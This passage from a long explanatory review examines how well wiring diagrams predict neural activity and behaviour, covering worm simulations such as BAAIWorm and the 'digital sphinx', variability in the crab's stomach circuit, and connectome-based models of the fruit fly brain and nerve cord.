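The most ambitious recent attempt is BAAIWorm, which researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University published in 2024. It models 136 neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, dividing each into compartments less than 2 micrometres long and using 14 types of ion channel. The researchers checked five neurons against electrode recordings and set the values for the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then used an optimisation program to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, without strictly requiring each synapse to match the known neurotransmitters.

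The simulated worm's body has 96 muscles and, unlike OpenWorm's, sends information back to the neurons. The worm zigzags towards food or an attractive chemical, much as real worms do.

After this tuning, the model reproduced the correlations between pairs of neurons with a mean squared error of 0.076, whose square root is about 0.28, a considerable error on a scale from −1 to 1. When the team removed synapses, gap junctions or the neurons' branches from the simulation, the worm no longer moved forward properly. This confirms that the simulated worm needs its connections, but most carefully tuned systems would fail without theirs. It would be more informative to remove one neuron, predict an unexpected change in behaviour and then find that change in living worms, as Yan's team did with PDB.

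*The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a 2025 essay by a neuroscientist who spent years watching worms, criticizes BAAIWorm for leaving out more than half of the worm's neurons, only being able to zigzag forward and not learning. Zanichelli and colleagues write that no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides.

### The digital sphinx

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how little a realistic gait proves by connecting a worm's nervous system to the body of a fruit fly. The journal *eLife* published the paper in August 2026 as a preprint, together with its reviews. The model works in a loop:

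- **Senses.** The simulated fly has 148 sensors, which report the angles of its legs and body and how fast they are changing. The researchers mixed these signals at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, without regard to whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else.
- **Nervous system.** The signals spread through the worm's 302 neurons. Synapse counts set the strengths of the connections, and the sending neuron's transmitter set the signs. The researchers did not tune either.
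- **Decoder.** An artificial neural network took the activity of the worm's motor neurons, compressed it into 16 numbers and turned these into commands for the 42 motors in the fly's six legs.

The researchers trained only the decoder, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs copied the recorded movements of real flies.

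The sphinx walked realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues call the model "scientifically meaningless". They argue that the worm's network merely turned the sensor signals into a rich mixture of activity, and the decoder learned to pick out the parts needed for walking. They think a randomly connected network would have done as well, and that training the worm's connections too would only have made the problem worse.

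Brunton and colleagues didn't test a random network. The *eLife* assessment rates the study as valuable and the evidence for its basic claim as solid, but calls for more extensive analyses, a better description of the methods and a discussion of the deeper difficulties of modelling brains. One reviewer wanted to see the connectome replaced with a random network, a shuffled connectome or a simpler system. Creamer and colleagues had run the shuffling test on their own model. If the sphinx walked equally well with a shuffled connectome, the worm's particular wiring would be irrelevant. If it walked worse, Brunton and colleagues would have to explain what the wiring contributed.

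Two other reviewers suspected that the worm's connectome might contribute something. A worm's crawling and a fly's stepping are both rhythmic, so the decoder could be using a rhythm that the worm's circuits produce. The paper gives some reason to doubt this, because it attributes the neurons' regular cycles to feedback from the stepping legs. One of these reviewers expected a behaviour such as visual navigation to be much harder to get from a worm's connectome.

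The same reviewer asked how anyone would have recognised a useless model if its makers had not known from the start that it was absurd. With a fly's connectome and correctly connected sensors, the same training might have produced an equally good walk, and nobody would have seen the model as absurd. Brunton and colleagues recommend connecting the simulated neurons to the correct muscles and senses, and using the model to make predictions that experimenters can test. BAAIWorm does have the right body for its nervous system. The sphinx shows that BAAIWorm's zigzag is poor evidence that the model is right, though it doesn't show that the model is wrong.

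### Models of part of the worm

Some modellers have made progress by attempting less. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, by Megan Morrison and Lai-Sang Young, published in December 2025, simulates only 15 neurons: 5 that promote forward movement, 8 that promote reversing, and the AVD pair, which has many connections with both groups. The activity of another 112 neurons that feed into these comes straight from recordings. The equation for each of the 15 is

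τ dxᵢ/dt = f(xᵢ) + β Σ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σ Aᵢⱼ max(0, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the activity of neuron i, and τ sets how fast activity changes. Without input, f moves any activity above 0.1 towards 1 and any activity below 0.1 towards −0.8, so a neuron tends to be either on or off. A separate constant for each neuron makes one of these states more stable. The W terms are gap junctions, which pull two neurons towards the same activity, and β sets their overall influence. The A terms are chemical synapses, which act only when the sending neuron's activity is above zero.

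Morrison and Young took W from the connectome and set A to zero wherever the connectome has no synapse. They fitted the other values of A, including their signs, to 22 recordings. The simulated neurons switch irregularly between the forward and reverse patterns, as real ones do, whereas some earlier network models settled into a cycle that repeated forever. Many finer statistics also match those of real neurons.

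The researchers chose τ to match the speed of switching, so the model doesn't predict that speed. They also had to leave out the PVC neurons of the touch circuit, because the recordings don't include them. The model can't run on its own because it needs 112 recorded neurons as input. But its few equations are simple enough to study, and experimenters could check its signs one connection at a time.

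Quilee Simeon and colleagues used models with no biological detail. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, they pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained several kinds of artificial neural network on the first half of each recording to predict the second half. The best forecasts stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. This is a good result, because small errors grow when a model bases each prediction on its previous ones. But the test was easier than Creamer's, since the networks had been trained on the first half of each worm's recording.

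For the type of network that gained most from extra data, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from this trend that forecasting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. That is 30 times as much data, or nearly five more doublings, and the trend may not continue that far.

### What would count as success

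Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original, and an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. By this standard, the digital sphinx is a good simulation of a walking fly, but it doesn't emulate anything.

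One grading scheme rates models by how much of the original they include: the connections, the share of neurons, the types of cell, learning, the detail within each neuron, chemical signalling and timing. A model must include at least 90% of an animal's neurons to count as a "whole brain", and BAAIWorm includes 45% of the worm's. Accuracy would be judged separately, by comparing the model with a real animal.

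The Asterisk essay argues that a faithful simulation of the worm is now feasible. Its writer is trying to build one and so has a stake in the answer, but the instruments have improved since 1998. Microscopes that light a whole slice of the worm at once are fast enough to follow activity throughout the brain, and the proteins that reveal this activity are much brighter. The writer proposes recording thousands of worms and using software to search for equations that fit the data, which would yield the missing connection strengths and electrical properties without an electrode on every neuron. The three-cell chain suggests that recordings alone may not be enough. In 2023, Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating the neurons systematically to work out how each responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

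Boyden and Kording, in their essay for The Transmitter, also want molecules, wiring and activity to be measured in the same animals. This matters because, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Such measurements would be difficult, since anatomists have completed only about ten maps of the worm's brain or nervous system, and the best recordings cover about half of its neurons.

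To pass Asterisk's test, a simulated worm on a simulated plate should behave like a real worm on a real one, respond the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and not drift further from reality over time. Taken literally, this may be too strict, because two real worms in the same situation won't make the same turns. It would be fairer to require that the simulation differ from a real worm no more than another real worm does. Boyden and Kording suggest removing an ion channel from the model, predicting the effect, and then editing that channel's gene in living worms to check the prediction.

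Kaufman's test is harder. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group to respond in the opposite way. They would then scan and simulate both groups and check whether each simulated worm responds as its original did. Worms learn by changing the strengths of the connections between their neurons, so a model of a generic worm would fail even if it crawled well. Kaufman would also want the simulated worms to be able to learn something new.

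## The crab's stomach circuit: one wiring diagram, many possible behaviours

Biologists have known for decades which connections excite and which inhibit in one small circuit in crabs and lobsters, whereas modellers of the worm have had to guess. The circuit, called the stomatogastric ganglion, is a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles. *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* puts the number of neurons at 25 to 30, depending on the species. Biologists can recognise each neuron from one animal to the next and record from it with an electrode, so they have worked out the connections by making one neuron fire and watching how another responds.

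The ganglion produces two rhythms. The gastric mill rhythm drives chewing, and the pyloric rhythm drives the pumping and filtering of chewed food. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* reports that the gastric mill cycle lasts 6 to 10 seconds and the pyloric cycle about one second. Both rhythms can continue after a biologist removes the ganglion and its neighbours from the animal and places them in a dish of salt water, which makes the rhythms unusually easy to study. In *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks* (1989), Harris-Warrick described the wiring of the pyloric circuit as "completely known", but wrote that how the circuit works was still an important research question.

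### A rhythm made by inhibition

The pyloric circuit has 14 neurons of six types, and none of its chemical synapses excites its target. The pacemaker consists of one AB neuron and two PD neurons, which fire bursts together because gap junctions connect them. Each burst inhibits two other types of neuron, LP and PY. When the burst ends, LP and PY rebound, becoming more excitable than they were before the inhibition and firing bursts of their own. LP fires first, then PY, and then the pacemaker starts the next cycle.

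LP recovers sooner partly because of the chemicals that inhibit it. AB releases glutamate, whose effect on these neurons wears off quickly, and PD releases acetylcholine, whose effect lasts longer. AB inhibits LP strongly and PD inhibits it weakly, while the reverse is true for PY.

The wiring diagram helps explain why the neurons take turns. But Harris-Warrick reports that early models, which combined the diagram with simple threshold neurons, could not account for the rhythm. Threshold neurons don't rebound, and they can't burst by themselves, whereas all 14 real neurons can in the right conditions. These abilities come from the ion channels in each neuron, which the diagram doesn't show.

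### The same wiring with different chemicals

A neuromodulator is a chemical that changes how neurons and synapses respond, often for seconds or minutes. More than 100 nerve fibres enter the ganglion and supply it with a changing mixture of these chemicals. When experimenters block the fibres, the pyloric rhythm usually stops. Adding dopamine, serotonin or octopamine to the dish can restart it, but Harris-Warrick reports that each produces a different rhythm. The rhythms differ in speed, burst timing and which neurons take part.

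To find out why, his group isolated neurons from one another and applied the chemicals again. Dopamine made one type of neuron burst rhythmically, silenced two others and made the rest fire steadily. One neuron's response to dopamine is therefore little help in predicting its neighbour's. Modulators also act on synapses, and can eliminate some while strengthening others.

Neuromodulators can even change whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. The neuron PD weakly inhibits the neuron IC through a chemical synapse, but a weak electrical connection pulls IC's voltage in the same direction as PD's. Suppose, for illustration, that the electrical effect is +0.3 and the chemical effect is −0.3, so they cancel. If dopamine weakens the chemical effect to −0.1, the total becomes +0.2 and PD excites IC. If octopamine strengthens it to −0.6, the total becomes −0.3 and PD inhibits IC. The experimenters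 saw both reversals in living neurons. Even a diagram that gives the sign of every connection may therefore be right for only one mixture of neuromodulators.

Some neurons switch between the two rhythms. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* describes one called LPG, which is usually active only in the pyloric rhythm. When experimenters silence the LP neuron and add a particular neuropeptide, LPG takes part in both rhythms, alternating long, slow bursts with short, fast ones. Marder (2012) writes in *Neuromodulation of Neuronal Circuits* that all nervous systems are subject to neuromodulation and that it often alters a circuit's output massively.

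### Twenty million model circuits

Modulators show that one wiring diagram can produce several behaviours in one animal. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely a circuit's properties must be set to produce one particular behaviour. They simplified the pyloric circuit to three model neurons, one each for the pacemaker, LP and PY, with seven inhibitory synapses between them. The current through a synapse is

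I = g × s × (V − E)

where V is the voltage of the receiving neuron and E is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls it. The value of s rises from 0 towards 1 as the sending neuron becomes active, and it changes more slowly at acetylcholine synapses than at glutamate ones. The strength of the synapse is g.

Prinz and colleagues gave each synapse a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), and also tried 1 for the three synapses onto PY. At 0 the synapse has no effect, and at 100 it almost fixes the receiving neuron's voltage. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different amounts of each ion channel. Each version behaved, on its own, like a real neuron of its type. Trying every combination gives

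5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 circuits

and simulating them all took a cluster of computers several months. To decide which ones worked, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts.

| Test | Circuits that passed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features within the lobsters' normal range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

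A modeller who had the correct diagram and signs but chose the other values at random from this set would get the natural rhythm about once in 45 attempts. In the failed attempts, some neurons fell silent or fired without pause, PY skipped every other cycle, or PY fired before LP. Knowing the exact synapse strengths would not have been enough either, because circuits with identical synapses but different neurons produced very different rhythms.

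The 452,516 successful circuits also differed widely from one another. All 150 combinations of model neurons could produce the natural rhythm with suitable synapses. The strengths of six of the seven synapses ranged from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in real animals.

Prinz and colleagues also tried a stricter definition of the rhythm. They picked three successful circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 633 matches for the medium one and hundreds for each of the others, and the strengths of most synapses still covered the full range. The wiring diagram allowed many behaviours, and even measuring one behaviour very precisely didn't reveal how strong the synapses were.

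Not every combination of values works, because a strong synapse in one place may need a weak one elsewhere to balance it. Averaging working circuits can therefore produce one that fails. Suppose a rhythm requires two strengths whose product is 1. One animal has 0.2 and 5, and another has 5 and 0.2, so both circuits work. The average animal has 2.6 and 2.6, whose product is 6.76, so its circuit fails. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues showed in 2002 that averaging can fail in this way even in models of a single neuron. Worm models that use synapse counts averaged across several animals run the same risk.

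### Do real animals vary this much?

A computer search can find circuits that would work, but it can't show which of them lobsters have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to challenge the conclusion that real circuits vary so widely. Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested each circuit in only one condition. A real circuit has to keep working as neuromodulator levels change, and many of the 452,516 model circuits might not.

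Direct measurements do show that single ion currents in the same identified neuron differ severalfold from animal to animal. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) connected living crab neurons, one at a time, to a simulated neuron and tried 49 combinations of synaptic strength and an added membrane current. Neurons of the same type differed considerably, but each could produce similar circuit activity at some settings. This supports the idea that one property can compensate for another, though it doesn't show how much of the range in the 2004 models occurs in nature.

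Hidden differences of this kind matter when conditions change. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out that neurons with very different properties can behave alike in isolation but respond unpredictably to the same disturbance. A model fitted only to the normal rhythm can likewise fail to predict how the circuit will respond to a disturbance.

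### What a map can settle

In the worm's touch circuit, the number of synapses poorly predicts which connections matter. The touch neurons in the tail make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron, but they connect to PVC, the one essential class, through just two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. In the head, only 2 of the touch neurons' 58 synapses lead to the essential interneuron, AVD.

The map can also show two routes from one neuron to opposite behaviours. The sensory neuron ADL detects a pheromone, a chemical that worms release. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the pheromone, while its gap junctions with a neuron called RMG promote gathering with other worms. A neuropeptide receptor on RMG can shut down the gap-junction route and leave the chemical synapses working. An anatomist can find both routes in the connectome but needs a recording of neural activity to tell which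 one a particular worm is using.

### How many neurons must someone record?

Prediction would be rather pointless if it required recording every neuron, so it matters whether recording a few is enough. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar developed a theory of this in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a simulated "teacher" network, which stands for the real nervous system. The student has the same connections as the teacher, with the same strengths and signs, but the properties of its neurons are unknown and have to be fitted.

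A standard equation for such a network is

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ gⱼ f(xⱼ + bⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the internal activity of neuron i, roughly its voltage, and τ sets how fast it changes. Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, taken from the connectome. The function f turns a neuron's activity into output. The gain gⱼ sets how strong that output is, and the bias bⱼ sets how easily the neuron becomes active. With 300 neurons, J has 90,000 known entries, and there are only 600 unknown gains and biases.

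Those 600 numbers can still determine how the network behaves, because signals go round in loops. Suppose two neurons excite each other with a strength of 1, f leaves activity unchanged and both biases are zero. If both neurons start with an activity of 1 and have a gain of g, their activity after a time t is e^((g − 1)t/τ). With a gain of 0.9, activity fades towards zero and is down to 0.14 after 20τ. With a gain of 1.1, it keeps growing and reaches 7.4 in the same time, even though the wiring is identical and the neurons are fairly similar.

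*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises the theoretical result that a fixed wiring diagram often allows many kinds of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine which one occurs. The number of neurons that must be recorded depends mainly on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, and much less on the network's size.

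The simplest case shows why. Suppose that each connection strength is the product of two known numbers, Jᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ, where m belongs to the receiving neuron and n to the sending one. Every neuron then receives the same combined signal, multiplied by its own m. Once any effect of the starting state has faded,

xᵢ(t) = mᵢ × k(t)

where k is a single pattern that the whole network shares. If a recorded neuron has an m of 0.5 and an activity of 0.2, then k is 0.4. An unrecorded neuron with an m of 1.5 must have an activity of 0.6, and one with an m of −1 must have −0.4. One recording is enough, whether the network has 300 neurons or 3,000. If the activity combines ten independent patterns, an experimenter needs about ten well-chosen recordings, because there are ten unknowns to solve for at each moment.

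The choice of neurons matters because recordings contain errors. An error of 0.05 in recording a neuron with an m of 1 makes the estimate of k wrong by 0.05, but the same error with an m of 0.1 makes it wrong by 0.5. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory can help identify the most informative neurons before anyone records from them.

This calculation needs the connectome, which supplies each neuron's m. Without a wiring diagram, a modeller can match every recorded neuron and still have the wrong mechanism. But even with one, a good student may not have learned the teacher's gains and biases. In the simple case, future values of k depend on the sum of all the neurons' outputs, each multiplied by its n. Many sets of gains and biases give the same sum over the range of activity in the recordings. Two students could match the teacher within that range but make different predictions when a stronger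 stimulus pushed k outside it.

The theory also starts with known connection strengths and signs, which anatomists can't fully provide. Creamer and colleagues had to fit the worm's to recordings. The teacher's properties also stay fixed, whereas a neuromodulator can change a real circuit's gains, biases and connection strengths within seconds. An experimenter studying the crab's stomach circuit might therefore have to record again after adding dopamine, and again after replacing it with serotonin.

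## The fruit fly: predictions from a larger wiring diagram

Brenner rejected the fruit fly as too complex when he was choosing an animal to map in the 1960s. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the whole brain of an adult female fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, give its size as more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. The final version of the map lists 139,255 neurons, about 460 times as many as the worm has.

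That map ends at the neck. The neurons that move a fly's legs and wings are in its nerve cord, which does much the same job as a spinal cord. Two maps from 2026, one of a female and one of a male, cover both the brain and the nerve cord. Bates, Phelps and colleagues present the female map in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. They found that sensory neurons in each part of the body are the main influence on the neurons that control that part, so each part has its own feedback loop. Longer neurons running between the brain and the cord link these loops.

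### Why a fly might be easier than a worm

With several hundred times as many neurons, the fly looks like the harder animal to predict, but people who model it have some advantages.

Many fly neurons fire spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing electrical pulses, while most worm neurons have responses that vary continuously in strength. A modeller can leave out much of the electrical detail of a spiking neuron and treat it as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. This simplification is less useful in the fly's visual system, where many neurons don't spike.

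Fly modellers also have a reasonable guess at the sign of nearly every connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits. Software trained on electron micrographs predicts which transmitter a synapse releases from the synapse's appearance. Modellers then assume that acetylcholine excites and that GABA and glutamate inhibit.

Cell types in the fly's visual system repeat many times. The eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, and behind each one is a column containing much the same types of neuron. A finding about one of these neurons probably holds for its hundreds of copies. In the worm, by contrast, most classes of neuron have only a few members.

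Researchers also have more experimental results to test predictions against. Geneticists can breed flies in which light activates a single type of neuron, and years of such experiments have linked particular neurons to feeding, grooming, turning and jumping.

### One number to adjust

Shiu and colleagues turned an early version of the 2024 map into a simulation of 127,400 neurons, all of which obey the same two equations:

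20 dv/dt = −52 − v + g
5 dg/dt = −g

Here v is a neuron's voltage in millivolts, t is time in milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons. When an excitatory neuron fires, it raises g in each of its targets by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, and an inhibitory neuron lowers g by the same amount. A neuron fires when its voltage rises above −45 millivolts, and the voltage then returns to −52 millivolts. One synapse can raise the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts, so about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at almost the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

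The researchers took every constant except 0.275 from earlier work. They chose that value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model was therefore tuned to one response, although people often call it untuned. The exact value doesn't matter much, since raising or lowering it by 30% reduced accuracy by only a few points.

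In the largest test, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Because only 14 types lifted the proboscis, guessing that none would do so would have scored 87%. The more impressive result is that the model found 10 of those 14 with a single false alarm. Of all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% were right, or 84% without this test.

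The most convincing results are predictions that common sense or synapse counts would not have suggested. Researchers thought that one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracted flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong, and experiments in living flies confirmed both parts of the prediction. In the grooming circuit, two groups of sensory neurons from the antennae connect directly to the same target, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the target, and recordings confirmed it. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, but nobody has yet tested that explanation.

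The model's errors also show what it leaves out. Activating a neuron called Phantom lifts the proboscis in real flies but does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that helps drive feeding, so in a living fly Phantom may work by releasing the third neuron from inhibition. Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so there is no inhibition to release. Another neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding in the fly but not in the model. When researchers blocked a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as though the neuron had been silenced. Usnea therefore probably acts through neuropeptides, which the map doesn't show.

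The model's predictions also depend heavily on the guess about glutamate. When the modellers assumed that it excites neurons rather than inhibits them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the screen's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 16%.

The fly's 91% and the worm's negative R² don't show that wiring predicts neural activity better in flies, because the two studies tested different kinds of prediction. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, most of them in no well-studied pathway. Shiu and colleagues mostly predicted whether a neuron would respond at all, in two circuits that biologists already understood fairly well, and they warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

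### Learning the missing values from a task

Researchers can also use a circuit's function to fill in what the map omits. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathways and trained it to detect motion. They pieced the wiring together from older maps of small parts of the visual system and repeated it across 721 columns. The network has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

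All neurons of a type share a resting voltage and a speed of response, and all connections between the same two types share a strength per synapse. This leaves only 734 numbers to find. Lappalainen and colleagues set them by training the network on clips from an animated film until it could estimate which way each part of the picture was moving. They used no recordings from flies in the training, but afterwards they compared the simulated neurons with real ones from 26 published studies.

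Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Biologists know the preference of 32 of the cell types in the model. The researchers trained 50 versions of the network. The ten best, taken together, predicted all 32 preferences correctly, and the single best predicted 30. Random guessing would get about 16 right.

To find out where this success came from, they took away parts of the method:

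| What the network had | Brighter or dimmer | Sensitive to direction | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained | good | good | good |
| Full wiring, random values | good | poor | poor |
| Signs and connections but no synapse counts, trained | good | good | poor |
| Only which cell types connect, trained | poor | poor | poor |

The wiring and the signs of the connections are therefore almost enough to predict whether a neuron prefers brighter or dimmer light. Predicting a preference for direction also requires training, and predicting the correct direction requires the number of synapses as well.

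The network also provides an explanation for direction sensitivity. T4c neurons respond to bright edges moving upwards. In the model, each T4c neuron receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the view and slower inhibition from a point slightly higher up. An edge moving upwards reaches the centre first, so the neuron responds before the inhibition arrives. When an edge moves downwards, it reaches the higher point first, so the inhibition arrives at the same time as the excitation and cancels much of it. This agrees with recordings from real T4 neurons.

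But not all 50 versions reached this solution. In some, T4c preferred downward motion, and in others it had no preference. The correct versions had an average error of 5.297 on the film clips, and those that preferred downward motion 5.316, so performance on the task hardly distinguishes them, but a recording from T4c easily does. The versions that had T4c right also had two of its input neurons right, so measuring one type of cell was enough to identify versions that were correct about the other two, much as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory would suggest.

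Lappalainen and colleagues think the approach works partly because each neuron connects to few of the others. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, training copies that had the same connections as the originals but not the same connection strengths. When the originals had 10% of all possible connections, the activity of units in the copies had a median correlation of 0.85 with the originals. With 80% of the connections, the median correlation was 0.38, presumably because a densely connected network can perform the same task in many more ways.

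### Where wiring fails to predict what a neuron sees

Comparing a model with published studies tests it only on neurons that researchers have chosen to study. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, measured the visual responses of 91 cell types themselves and compared them with predictions from the wiring. The wiring predicted some properties well, such as whether a neuron prefers lines at a particular angle, but predicted others poorly, such as how large an area of the view it responds to. A neuron's few strong inputs also influenced its responses much more than its many weak ones did.

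A neuron's preference for certain angles depends on how its inputs are arranged in space, which a wiring diagram records directly. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, had already used such arrangements to predict that six little-known cell types detect the angle of lines and edges. The area a neuron responds to may depend more on how strongly weak and indirect inputs affect it, and synapse counts are a poorer guide to that. *Linking structure and function* (2025), a commentary in *Nature Methods*, argues that fly maps already show that function can be predicted from structure. That is fair for angle and direction of motion but too broad in general.

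### A brain and nerve cord in a simulated body

In an October 2026 preprint, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues went further than either of the 2024 models. They simulated 172,433 neurons from the female brain-and-cord map, using Shiu's equations and constants unchanged, and connected them to a simulated fly's body. Twenty simulated flies, differing in their random inputs, each explored nine arenas that contained 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls.

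| Simulated fly | Sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired at random | 5.80 (18%) |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk, no brain | 2.20 (7%) |

The mushroom body is the fly's main centre for learning about smells. The rewired networks changed each neuron's partners but kept the number and signs of its connections, which makes them a much stricter control than the digital sphinx had.

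How much the result means depends on the rules that join the network to the body, which the researchers wrote by hand. One rule compares the odour on the two sides of the head and shortens the strides of the legs on the stronger side, which turns the fly towards the smell. The rule takes this comparison straight from the arena, not from the network. A difference of 0.3% between the sides is enough for a nearly full turn. The network supplies one number, v, which says how attractive the smell is, and the strides on the stronger side are multiplied by

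1 − 0.8 × e × v

where e is close to 1 when the two sides clearly differ. The result can't go below 0.3. With the measured wiring, v averages 1.41, so the strides shrink by the full 70%. In the rewired flies it averages 0.11, and they shrink by only 9%.

The researchers then removed the mushroom body and fixed v at 1.44. In an arena with three sources, all 20 flies found all three, just as they had with an intact brain. Rewired flies with the same fixed v found 2.55 on average. The simulated fly can therefore find food with a constant in place of its mushroom body, because the rule steers it. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn. They had also set the scale of v using the intact network, so a rewired fly with its own scale might have done much better than 18%. The comparison does show, more narrowly, that a smell produces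 a far stronger signal at the mushroom body's outputs when the wiring is intact.

Even the walking comes mostly from the body model, which has its own program for stepping. The neurons that drive the leg muscles only make the strides longer or shorter.

### Eight pathways that fell short

The tests without a body are more informative. Minnick and colleagues stimulated 15 pathways with known functions, having written down three criteria for success beforehand. The signal had to reach its target, fail to do so when the wiring was shuffled, and match what happens in the animal. Seven pathways met all three criteria, including those for tasting sugar and bitterness, detecting an approaching object, and starting grooming.

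| Pathway | Result in the model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Giant fibre to the jumping muscle's motor neuron | no response until the researchers added a connection by hand | gap junctions, which the map doesn't record |
| DNa01, for turning | worked only from the left in a silent network | ongoing activity |
| DNp09, for walking forwards | almost no effect, or less leg activity when other neurons were active | ongoing activity, and perhaps the fly's internal state |
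| MDN, for walking backwards | activated leg neurons, but the model can only step forwards | nothing in the map; the walking rule is at fault |
| LC4, for approaching objects | no response at the standard stimulus, some at twice that rate | perhaps only a stronger stimulus |
| Sugar sensors on the legs | no response | unclear; the known route supplies 0.02% of the target's input |
| LC16, for retreating | no response at any rate | unclear |
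| LC10a, for courtship | leg activity, but also after rewiring | unclear |

Turning neurons need ongoing activity because they work partly by quietening the legs on one side, and a silent leg can't get any quieter.

Two of the seven successes are doubtful. DNa02 and PFL3 passed because stimulating them on one side raised the activity of the leg neurons on that side. In the simulated body, this turns the fly away from the stimulated side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. The sugar pathway passed only narrowly. Shiu and colleagues set their model's one free parameter so that sugar neurons firing 100 times a second would strongly activate MN9. With the same value on the new map, MN9 stays silent at that rate and fires about twice a second when the rate is doubled. The maps come from different flies and were made with different software for finding synapses. The new map's software finds only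 about a fifth as many outgoing synapses from the mushroom body's main cells as in an earlier map. The parameter may therefore need a different value for each connectome.

In general, pathways that supplied at least 2% of their target's input activated that target at some level of stimulation, and those that supplied 0.03% or less did not. This rule could help researchers decide which predictions from a map to trust, but so far it comes from one model of one fly.

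### Too many cells for every smell

In a real fly, a smell activates about 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons. In the model, it activated 68%, and different smells activated mostly the same cells. Once the network had started up, 67% kept firing with no smell.

Minnick and colleagues traced this to a loop between the neurons that carry smells into the brain and a group of local neurons that excite them. In the fly, much of this excitation passes through gap junctions. The model has none and treats every chemical synapse between these cells as fully effective. When the researchers reduced the local neurons' output to 15% of its original strength, the share of active Kenyon cells fell to 6%. They chose the reduction to match the fly, so the match isn't a prediction. The result still shows that synapse counts can badly misrepresent the strength of connections, even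 for a whole class of neurons.

The model also had the wrong sign for APL, a pair of large neurons that normally inhibit Kenyon cells. They release GABA, but the image software had labelled them as releasing acetylcholine, so in the model they excited Kenyon cells instead. Correcting this reduced the share of active Kenyon cells only from 68% to 42%. The software gave the wrong sign for only 4.5% of the roughly 60,000 neurons in the map whose transmitters biologists have verified, but an error in one influential pair can have a large effect on the model.

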